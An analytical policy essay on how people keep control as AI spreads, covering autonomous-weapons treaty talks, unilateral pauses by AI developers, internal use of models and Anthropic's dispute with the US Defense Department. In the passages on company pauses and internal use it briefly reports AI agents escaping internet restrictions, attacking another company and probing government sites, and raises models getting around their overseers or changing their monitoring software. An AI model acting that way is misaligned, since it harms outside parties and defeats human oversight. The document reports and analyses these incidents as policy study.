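The share of firms that use AI is a poor measure of how much influence people have lost, because a firm may use AI only to tidy up emails. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, though each has an obvious weakness.

| What to measure | Warning sign | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national income paid for work | A long fall | Trade and taxes also affect it, and wages may rise before they collapse |
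| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | A rise | A manager may sign decisions that the AI made |
| Money that AI systems spend without supervision | A rise | Companies may not record it or want to publish it |
| Share of popular content made mainly by people | A fall | It is hard to tell who made something |
| Complexity of new laws | A rise | Laws were complicated long before AI |

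Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how these changes affect each other, for example by measuring how much lobbying AI does. A fall in the share of income that goes to wages would be more worrying if companies were also using AI to write the tax laws.

One proposal is to measure whether democratic procedures still change decisions, which may be the most useful test. A town could record how often residents objected to an AI-drafted plan and how often the council then changed it. If the council changed 30 of 100 contested plans one year and 4 of 100 five years later, residents would have reason to worry, though the plans might have improved. To find out, they could ask an independent panel to judge a sample of the objections the council rejected.

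## Whether limits on AI use hold when rivals do not keep them

A town council that wants its residents to keep their influence could limit the decisions it hands to AI, but it couldn't stop the next town from using looser rules to attract employers. Stix et al. and Kulveit et al. both expect this kind of pressure to gradually weaken limits. Governments have already faced this problem in Geneva, where they have argued about autonomous weapons since 2014, and leading AI companies faced it in 2026, when they several times held back their own work while competitors carried on.

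### A game between two armies

Suppose two hostile countries, North and South, have drones that can't fire until a soldier approves the target. If only one country drops this rule, its drones become faster than the enemy's, which raises its result by 4 and lowers the enemy's by 4. If both drop it, these effects cancel out. Each country that drops the rule also makes accidents and unintended escalation more likely, which lowers both countries' results by 2. The table gives North's result first and South's second.

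| | South keeps the rule | South drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps the rule** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| **North drops it** | 2, −6 | −4, −4 |

If South keeps the rule, North gets 2 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. If South drops it, North gets −4 by dropping it too and −6 by keeping it. North therefore does better without the rule whatever South does, and South is in the same position. Both drop it and get −4, though both would get 0 if they both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

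North is tempted because the advantage it gains (E, here 4) is larger than the danger it creates for itself (D, here 2). A treaty can add a penalty F, which a violator pays with probability p, the chance that somebody catches it. North then has reason to keep the rule when

D + pF > E

If the penalty is 5, inspectors have to catch more than 40% of violations to deter them. If they catch only 30%, the expected penalty is 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2 from breaking the rule.

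Detection can help even if nobody imposes a penalty, because the other side can respond. Suppose the payoffs are yearly and both countries look ten years ahead. North secretly drops the rule, and South finds out after a year and drops it too. North gets 2 in the first year and −4 in each of the other nine, for a total of −34 instead of the 0 it could have had. On these numbers, North gains by cheating only if it stays secret for almost seven years. But the threat of a response deters cheating only if South can catch up. If a year's head start wins the war, or gives a company a permanent hold on a market, the response comes too late.

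The result also depends on how dangerous each side thinks the technology is. If dropping the rule left each side 5 worse off because of accidents and escalation, North would keep the rule without a treaty, even if South dropped it. Similarly, a general who expects autonomous drones to kill his own soldiers would avoid them without a treaty. Some disagreements about whether limits can survive competition are therefore about how dangerous the technology is.

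### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

In 2013, the advocacy group Article 36 proposed that states require meaningful human control over every individual attack. States began discussing autonomous weapons the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule that all the others want.

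The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users can't predict. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, but Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, worries that a machine won't recognise them. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* quotes her as saying that machines don't understand "the contextual signals" as a person does.

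Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law covers these weapons and that they could reduce harm in war. Russia called human control important but wants each state to choose its own methods, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Inspectors cannot find a violation if each state may decide what its own promise means.

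The United States also opposes binding rules. It proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, WGCU reports. Its own policy, a Pentagon directive from 2023, requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and by late September the Pentagon hadn't published one, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. France has gone further on its own. It rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons for its forces but permits "partially autonomous" ones, as AFP explains in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*

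The war in Ukraine shows why armies find it hard to give up the advantage of autonomous weapons. When jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, the drone can carry on only if it doesn't need approval to pick its target. In July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Its operators had sent it towards the area, but its onboard AI chose the target, according to *New York Times* reporting described in Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026). The drone carried an Nvidia chip that the company hadn't designed for military use.

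Such a strike is also hard to verify. Ukrainian investigators had to examine the wreckage to work out how the drone had chosen its target. A November NPR report carried by WGCU still described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine as remotely controlled by humans. The two accounts may concern different drones, but outsiders often can't tell how involved a person was in an attack. Inspectors can photograph missile silos from space to count them, but the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which an army can change after the inspectors leave. In the inequality, E is large and p is small.

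### What the experts agreed in September

A group of government experts adopted non-binding "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without its operator intervening.

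Just before the vote, the Dutch chair put on record how the group understood this description. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that it applies to a system based on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can attack by itself presumably counts even if its army always requires a soldier to approve the shot. He also distinguished between two ways of choosing targets. If officers send a weapon against a particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets themselves, but if they tell it to look for tanks and it decides which ones to hit, the weapon falls under the description.

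A test of capability is easier to apply than a test of use, because an inspector can examine a drone without having watched it in battle. But a capability test may cover too much. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), objects to the phrase "operating together", which replaced earlier wording about "functionally integrated" components. Under the earlier wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery wouldn't have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, sensors and software across a network might become part of an autonomous weapon just because they could help it find a target. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

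The experts had more trouble with the human role. Earlier drafts asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking whether people could exercise it indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. A late draft made the idea fairly concrete. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it called for:

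- a responsible chain of command that can judge whether an attack is lawful;
- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets or mission;
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

This resembles the limits the wholesaler set for its payment agent. It restricts what can go wrong between launch and the moment someone switches the weapon off, without requiring anyone to approve each strike.

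The final report is weaker. US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, according to a *Washington Post* report that IANS summarises. They removed a requirement for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack, and another for weapons to be predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also lists the loss of explainability, traceability, ethical considerations and all references to design and development.

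The remaining text says that control and human judgment are necessary for obeying the law of armed conflict, and it includes some measures for exercising them. Italy's delegate described people as exercising their role "directly or indirectly". France regretted that the report didn't limit a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human control. The chair pointed out that, under the report, people should still be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects, which keeps part of what the word "predictable" would have required.

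So the text seems to allow a commander to set limits in advance, launch the weapon and let it choose its targets. Her control could still be meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require her to approve each strike, provided that she understands the weapon and it responds to the reasons that matter. But she can't understand a weapon that behaves unpredictably, and if nobody can trace why it fired, it is hard to hold anyone responsible. In a separate working paper on the draft, the ICRC (2026) had described the predictability requirement as helping to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The cuts therefore removed much of what would have made advance limits meaningful.

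Some states read even the remaining words narrowly. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but thought the result was a solid basis for a treaty.

### The November conference

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the CCW's five-yearly review conference would start negotiations on 16 November. They had a majority. In September, 76 states, 70 of them voting members of the CCW, supported negotiations. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. Just before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to write a new protocol to the CCW.

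Early on 21 November, the conference instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to continue working on an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

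Both reactions are reasonable. All the major military powers in the CCW have now accepted a common description of these weapons, and the United States praised it as something that had "long eluded" the group. But after twelve years no state has given up a weapon because of the talks, and because the talks run by consensus, the states that would lose most from a rule can decide what it says. The talks also leave out most of the AI that armies already use. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow" because it didn't cover AI that proposes targets for people to approve. An army could accept every limit on autonomous weapons and still have officers approving a machine's suggestions faster than they can check them.

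If the experts fail again, supporters could seek a treaty in another forum. Stop Killer Robots has named the UN General Assembly as a possible one, according to Anews. No single country could block a treaty there, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could refuse to sign it.

### Pledges and pauses by AI companies

AI developers have the same problem on a smaller scale. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of models for which it didn't have adequate safeguards. Such a promise doesn't slow a developer until it lacks those safeguards. The new version of Anthropic's safety policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

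The new rule reflects the incentives in the payoff table, but in a close race it can leave nobody willing to stop. Suppose three developers are within two months of each other and all follow this rule. None has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if each thinks its models are unsafe and would gladly pause if the other two did.

Yet companies did pause that summer. OpenAI paused part of its training in August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

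On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a much wider pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India reports that an agent had got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press instead links the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents probed US government sites. A few days after the announcement, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

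| Restraint | Did rivals have to match it? | How long it lasted | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | No | September 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic rewrote its policy, citing competition |
| OpenAI's August pause | No | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI decided to resume |
| Anthropic's pause of risky training | No | Several weeks | Anthropic decided to resume |
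| OpenAI's September pause | No | Open-ended when announced | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Open-ended when announced | OpenAI's decision |

All five were unilateral, which the simplest reading of the payoff table wouldn't predict. Competitors didn't wait. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, just after the news that OpenAI had shelved its model.

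The companies were probably protecting themselves. An agent that breaks into another company's computers exposes the developer that lost track of it to lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so the danger to the developer (D) is unusually large. A developer also loses little by pausing for a few weeks. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra while still selling GPT-6 Astra, which was among the best models available. These episodes are good evidence that developers will stop briefly to fix faults that hurt them, but much weaker evidence about whether a developer would stop for a year because of a danger that falls mainly on other people.

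Proposals followed for developers to slow down together. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. He proposed embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, as well as industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries. A company can take only the first of these three steps alone. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

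Amodei's three steps depend on one another. Companies can't coordinate their pace unless each can check what the others are training, and the public learned of most of the summer's pauses from the companies that paused. Embedded evaluators could raise p if they were free to tell the other companies or a regulator that a company had ended its pause early. A penalty for ending a pause early is harder to arrange. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law, so governments would probably have to permit such an agreement or impose it. President Trump said in September that he would never "stifle" AI.

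OpenAI's November proposal for capability thresholds has the same weakness. If OpenAI alone stops at the first threshold, it bears the whole burden of stopping, and the public still faces the danger from developers that don't stop.

### Why some bans have lasted

In 1995, CCW members agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the ban has largely held. Armies gave up little, since the treaty let them keep using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and few blinding lasers had entered service. The rule was also narrow enough for a soldier to understand. E in the inequality was small from the start, so the ban could last without much inspection.

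Landmines were harder to ban because many armies already relied on them. Countries frustrated by the consensus rule left the UN process and wrote their own treaty, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines outright. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty still influenced some countries outside it. The United States, for instance, gradually stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stockpile.

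That influence weakened when the threat grew. The United States agreed in 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the convention, citing the danger from Russia, which had never been bound by it. The convention had held for a quarter of a century in countries that didn't expect a land war, but several of them decided to leave once they had a neighbour that used mines and might invade.

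Inspection made a difference to how well two older weapons bans held. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building up an enormous biological weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But inspectors can't find everything, and Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

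The company pauses have a closer precedent in biology. In 1974, a group of leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules to replace the pause. The pause was short and involved fairly few laboratories, many of which depended on public money that the government could withhold. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they answer to investors who want them to move quickly.

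Autonomous weapons look more like landmines than blinding lasers, except that they are more useful and harder to inspect. A treaty limited to weapons that target people might have better prospects than a general one, because armies could still use autonomous systems against missiles and tanks. But it would also cover drones that hunt infantry, which armies at war value highly, and a country under attack from such drones would find the treaty hard to keep. A treaty without the major powers could still discourage other states from buying these weapons and companies from supplying them, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a country that had refused to sign.

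### Models that anyone can download

Even if every leading developer kept to a limit, a slightly less capable model might already be available to download. In *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated the delay by comparing scores on its index of AI capabilities. At that rate, if a company withholds a dangerous ability, others can get something similar without its permission about three months later.

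Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index in late September 2026. Xiaomi put its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The gap in scores doesn't convert directly into a time lag in months, and an average score can hide a larger gap in a worrying ability, such as breaking into computers.

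The lag might also grow if the leading companies stopped. Developers of open-weight models may depend partly on those companies, because they can learn from published research and train on the answers of stronger models. If so, a pause by the leading companies would slow these developers too, though probably not at once.

The lag still gives defenders some time. If a new model can find security holes in hospital software, three months may be enough for the software's makers to use it first and fix the worst ones. But that isn't enough time for a legislature to pass a law or for every small hospital to install the fixes. Limiting release is therefore more useful for giving defenders a limited time to prepare than for keeping an ability from spreading.

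### Staff who use AI without permission

Limits can fail inside an organisation too. Suppose the bank forbids coding agents, and one of its programmers quietly uses one through a personal account. He finishes ten repairs a week while his colleagues finish six. If their manager rewards speed and doesn't ask how he does it, his colleagues have the same incentive to break the rule as North and South had. Each programmer gains by breaking it, but the bank ends up with customer data on computers it doesn't control.

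Many employees report such use. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, *AI at Work Is Here. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2024), 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of employees admitted to breaking their employer's policies when using AI, including by giving company information to public tools.

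Many employers had no rule, as the Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses suggests, so the first figure doesn't mean that 78% were breaking one. The second figure is the better measure of disobedience, but it covers everything from translating an email against the rules to uploading a client's accounts. Both surveys also predate today's agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot if they have a password.

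A ban that staff ignore can leave an employer with less control than permission would. If the bank provides an approved agent, it can log what the agent does, restrict what it can reach and switch it off. It can do none of this for an agent on a programmer's personal account. The bank would do better to approve a tool for ordinary work and ban only the few things that matter most, such as access to the live customer database, which it can block by withholding the password.

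## What holding back a release controls, and who is left in control

A bank can keep an AI agent out of one database by withholding a password, but the agent's developer can withhold the whole agent or part of what it can do, as two developers did in 2026.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, through which it provided its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity. Defenders could use the model to find and fix security holes in software before attackers found them. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department.

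OpenAI instead restricted what most users could do with GPT-6 Astra. It began releasing the model in September and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber abilities under its own safety policy. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get full access to those abilities.

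| Danger | Few people get the model (Mythos Preview) | Many get the model, few get its full cyber functions (Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| Public misuse | Prevented, unless someone leaks or steals the model | Reduced for hacking, if the refusals hold |
| Mass dependence | Prevented while the restriction lasts | Not prevented |
| Hurried integration | Confined to the selected customers | Not prevented |

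A criminal without access to a model can't ask it for a way into a hospital's computers. If he has access to a version that refuses such requests, he can keep rewording his question until the model answers. The hospital's own security engineer may need to ask the same question, so a strict filter also hinders defenders.

Withholding the whole model also keeps other organisations from depending on it. If the bank never has the agent, it can't lose the ability to work without it, and its managers can't rush to connect it to live systems to match a rival that did so last week.

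### What goes on inside the company

Neither kind of restriction stops a developer from using the model itself. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, as of August, up from under 1% in February.

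Anthropic reported all these figures about itself, and it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The share of code Claude wrote is also a rough measure of its influence, because an engineer may have specified exactly what the code should do or may have accepted it after a glance.

Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of development, which is compatible with the other figures. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a research project and AI makes it five times faster. The project then takes 60% + 8% = 68% of the original time, so the pace rises by 47%. Even if coding took no time, the pace would rise by only 67%, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers and check results. To go faster still, a company would have to spend less time on these, and checking is probably the easiest to cut. The modest gain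 in speed is therefore some reassurance about how fast AI will improve, but much less about how closely people are supervising it.

A developer can also come to depend on its own model, as the bank could on its coding agent, even if it withholds the model from the public.

Holding back a release also doesn't protect outsiders from accidents during development. In 2026, AI systems under test or in training at several laboratories reached outside computer systems without authorisation. The owners of those outside systems were exposed to the AI whether or not they had adopted it.

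People who want to keep control by limiting adoption therefore also need to limit testing and internal use. The pauses after these incidents did cover training and testing, at least for a few weeks. A lasting limit could resemble the wholesaler's rules for its payment agent. For example, a developer might let a model run experiments for its successor on isolated computers, but not let it change the software that monitors it or approve its own changes.

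### Which rules cover internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the clearest law on internal use. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's emergency services office. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to resemble California's law.

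California's law relies mostly on disclosure. A company that accurately describes modest precautions and follows them will generally comply. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that broke into one firm's network and copied its files would probably fall far below that threshold.

The EU AI Act covers less of this stage. Its duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so they probably don't apply to a model that a developer uses only in its own offices in California.

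Company policies go further in some respects. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Classifying Astra as Critical therefore committed OpenAI to precautions inside the company as well as restrictions on customers. OpenAI has also introduced safety reviews before internal use. Since its rewrite in February, Anthropic's policy has relied on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Both companies can rewrite these policies, which is one reason people want auditors and embedded evaluators to check what the companies do.

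### Who keeps access

When a developer restricts a model, it keeps its own access and decides who else gets it. Before anyone outside Anthropic could use Mythos, the company briefed senior officials at several US agencies, and it later gave government partners access. The court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA started using it in April.

Choosing who can use a model is a form of power. Suppose 1,000 companies make software for hospitals, and a developer lets 50 of them use a model that finds security holes. Those 50 can fix their products first. If a model with similar abilities becomes free to download three months later, attackers will turn to the other 950. The choice may still be a good one if the 50 supply most hospitals, because it then protects most patients. But the developer has made a decision that people would normally expect a public authority to make,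 and a small company left off the list has nobody to appeal to.

Governments can also influence whether a model is released. TechSpot reports that Anthropic and the Trump administration reached an agreement in June that let the company release its Fable and Mythos models, after a shutdown tied to security concerns. The public had no part in deciding on the shutdown or the release.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre also worries that very powerful AI could concentrate power in a few companies, in governments, or in the AI systems themselves. His first remedy is not to build AI that surpasses people, because whoever controls it could use it to replace whole groups of people.

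### Whether open models would spread power

Supporters of open-weight models propose a more direct answer, which is to let everyone have the model. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep running it if the developer goes bankrupt, triples its prices or stops serving hospitals. Outsiders can study the model without asking permission.

Aguirre objects that users generally remove an open model's safeguards. He also doubts that open models will do more against concentrated power than open operating systems did, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate that market. But open operating systems did more than he suggests. Linux, which is open, runs most of the world's servers, and Google built Android on it. Open software gave thousands of companies something to build on, even if ordinary users still deal mainly with Microsoft, Apple and Google.

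A bigger difficulty is that a model is of little use without computers to run it. Suppose each copy needs a machine costing $200,000. A hospital buys one, and a government spends $2 billion on 10,000 of them. They have the same model, but the government can do 10,000 times as much work with it. Publishing the model protects the hospital against a supplier that cuts it off, but hardly changes the balance between the hospital and the government. Publication would also let an army use the model without any company's permission.

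Open models are probably a good way to avoid depending on one supplier, but a poor choice for abilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands, because nobody can recall a published model. Aguirre would rather have non-profits or public bodies under democratic oversight build AI, and would like AI assistants to have a duty to put their users first. He also suggests a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens. This would spread the money more widely, but citizens would still have no say in how a company uses a model it hasn't released unless the fund also votes its shares.

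### Anthropic's two limits on military use

A company and a government may also disagree about which of them should decide how the government uses a model. Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, have argued about this since late 2025.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the defence department had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

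In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each. He wrote that today's AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Nobody has time to read all of them, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of any person's life. "All lawful uses" would therefore include a kind of surveillance that lawmakers never considered.

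The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. The two sides described nearly the same forbidden uses but disagreed about who could forbid them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

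The department had a reasonable worry about emergencies. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told the court that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing incoming missiles may not have time to get a company's approval. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier may criticise the government or turn down its business, but creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

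Anthropic says it never wanted to take part in operational decisions and that its two limits concern broad areas of use. But granting an exception during a battle would be an operational decision. If Michael's account is right, a flat prohibition would have kept Anthropic out of such decisions better than one it could lift over the phone.

The limit on weapons was also hard to define. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) shows that whether a weapon fits this description depends heavily on how one defines the loop. The US Air Force is developing unmanned aircraft that fly alongside a piloted one, and a former Air Force secretary compared the pilot to someone calling plays in American football. That pilot might count as on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, considers a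 person who only gives the initial order to be out of it.

DiNapoli, an army lawyer, wants the department to stop describing human involvement in terms of loops and instead require meaningful human control over targeting, which people could establish at several stages of a system's development and use. He thinks American practice already amounts to this, though in a disjointed way. The two sides would have had less to argue about under a contract that limited the type of target and the area and duration of an attack, as the late Geneva draft did.

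### The break

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

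On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said no company doing business with the military could do any with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days to stop using it, which suggests it had built Claude much more deeply into its work.

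Anthropic's refusal controlled what Anthropic would supply, but the US Defense Department could turn to other suppliers. OpenAI soon made its own deal with the department, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran, TechSpot reports.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. A district judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled against it on 25 September.

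| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk, under the law at issue | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have hostile intentions? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful and permanently blocked | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

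The difference in wording explains much of the split. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court didn't dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice. The court found that the department could reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malice too.

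The evidence for that fear was weak. A version of Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The department also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. It didn't claim that the company had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that, on the appeals court's reasoning, a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection might count as a supply chain risk.

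### What Anthropic could actually control

According to the California ruling, once the department had a model, Anthropic couldn't change it, shut it down, or see what officials typed into it. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The two limits existed only in a contract.

On the checklist for real control, Anthropic had authority but lacked information and effective means. If an official had used Claude to compile files on 10,000 Americans, the company would probably have learned of it from the press. The contract still had some value, because officials may be reluctant to break written terms and a whistleblower could point to them. But Anthropic had little more than nominal control over the use of a model the department already had.

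Anthropic had more control earlier, when it trained the model and decided whether to supply it. The appeals court gave weight to this. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company couldn't alter the model afterwards. A developer that wants to limit what its customers do therefore has to act mostly during development, when customers can't see what it is doing. That gives an army good reason to test a model thoroughly before relying on it, and the department did run such tests on Claude.

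### Where the dispute stands

By late November 2026, only one of the two designations still applied to Anthropic. On 13 October it had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, defence contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

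If the ruling stands, a developer may still refuse a military use, but it could lose far more than the contract in question. Anthropic gave the court evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A smaller company might not be able to afford such losses, and would then have to drop its limits once the government objected to them.

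The department is right that voters didn't elect Anthropic, but "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date, as Anthropic argues. Congress could deal with both problems by writing the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind the department whichever company supplied its AI, and voters could remove the legislators who set them. Someone would still have to check that the department complied. Because much of the use is secret, that person would need a security clearance and the right to see what officials ask the model to do.

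## Whether human reviewers catch the errors they are there to catch

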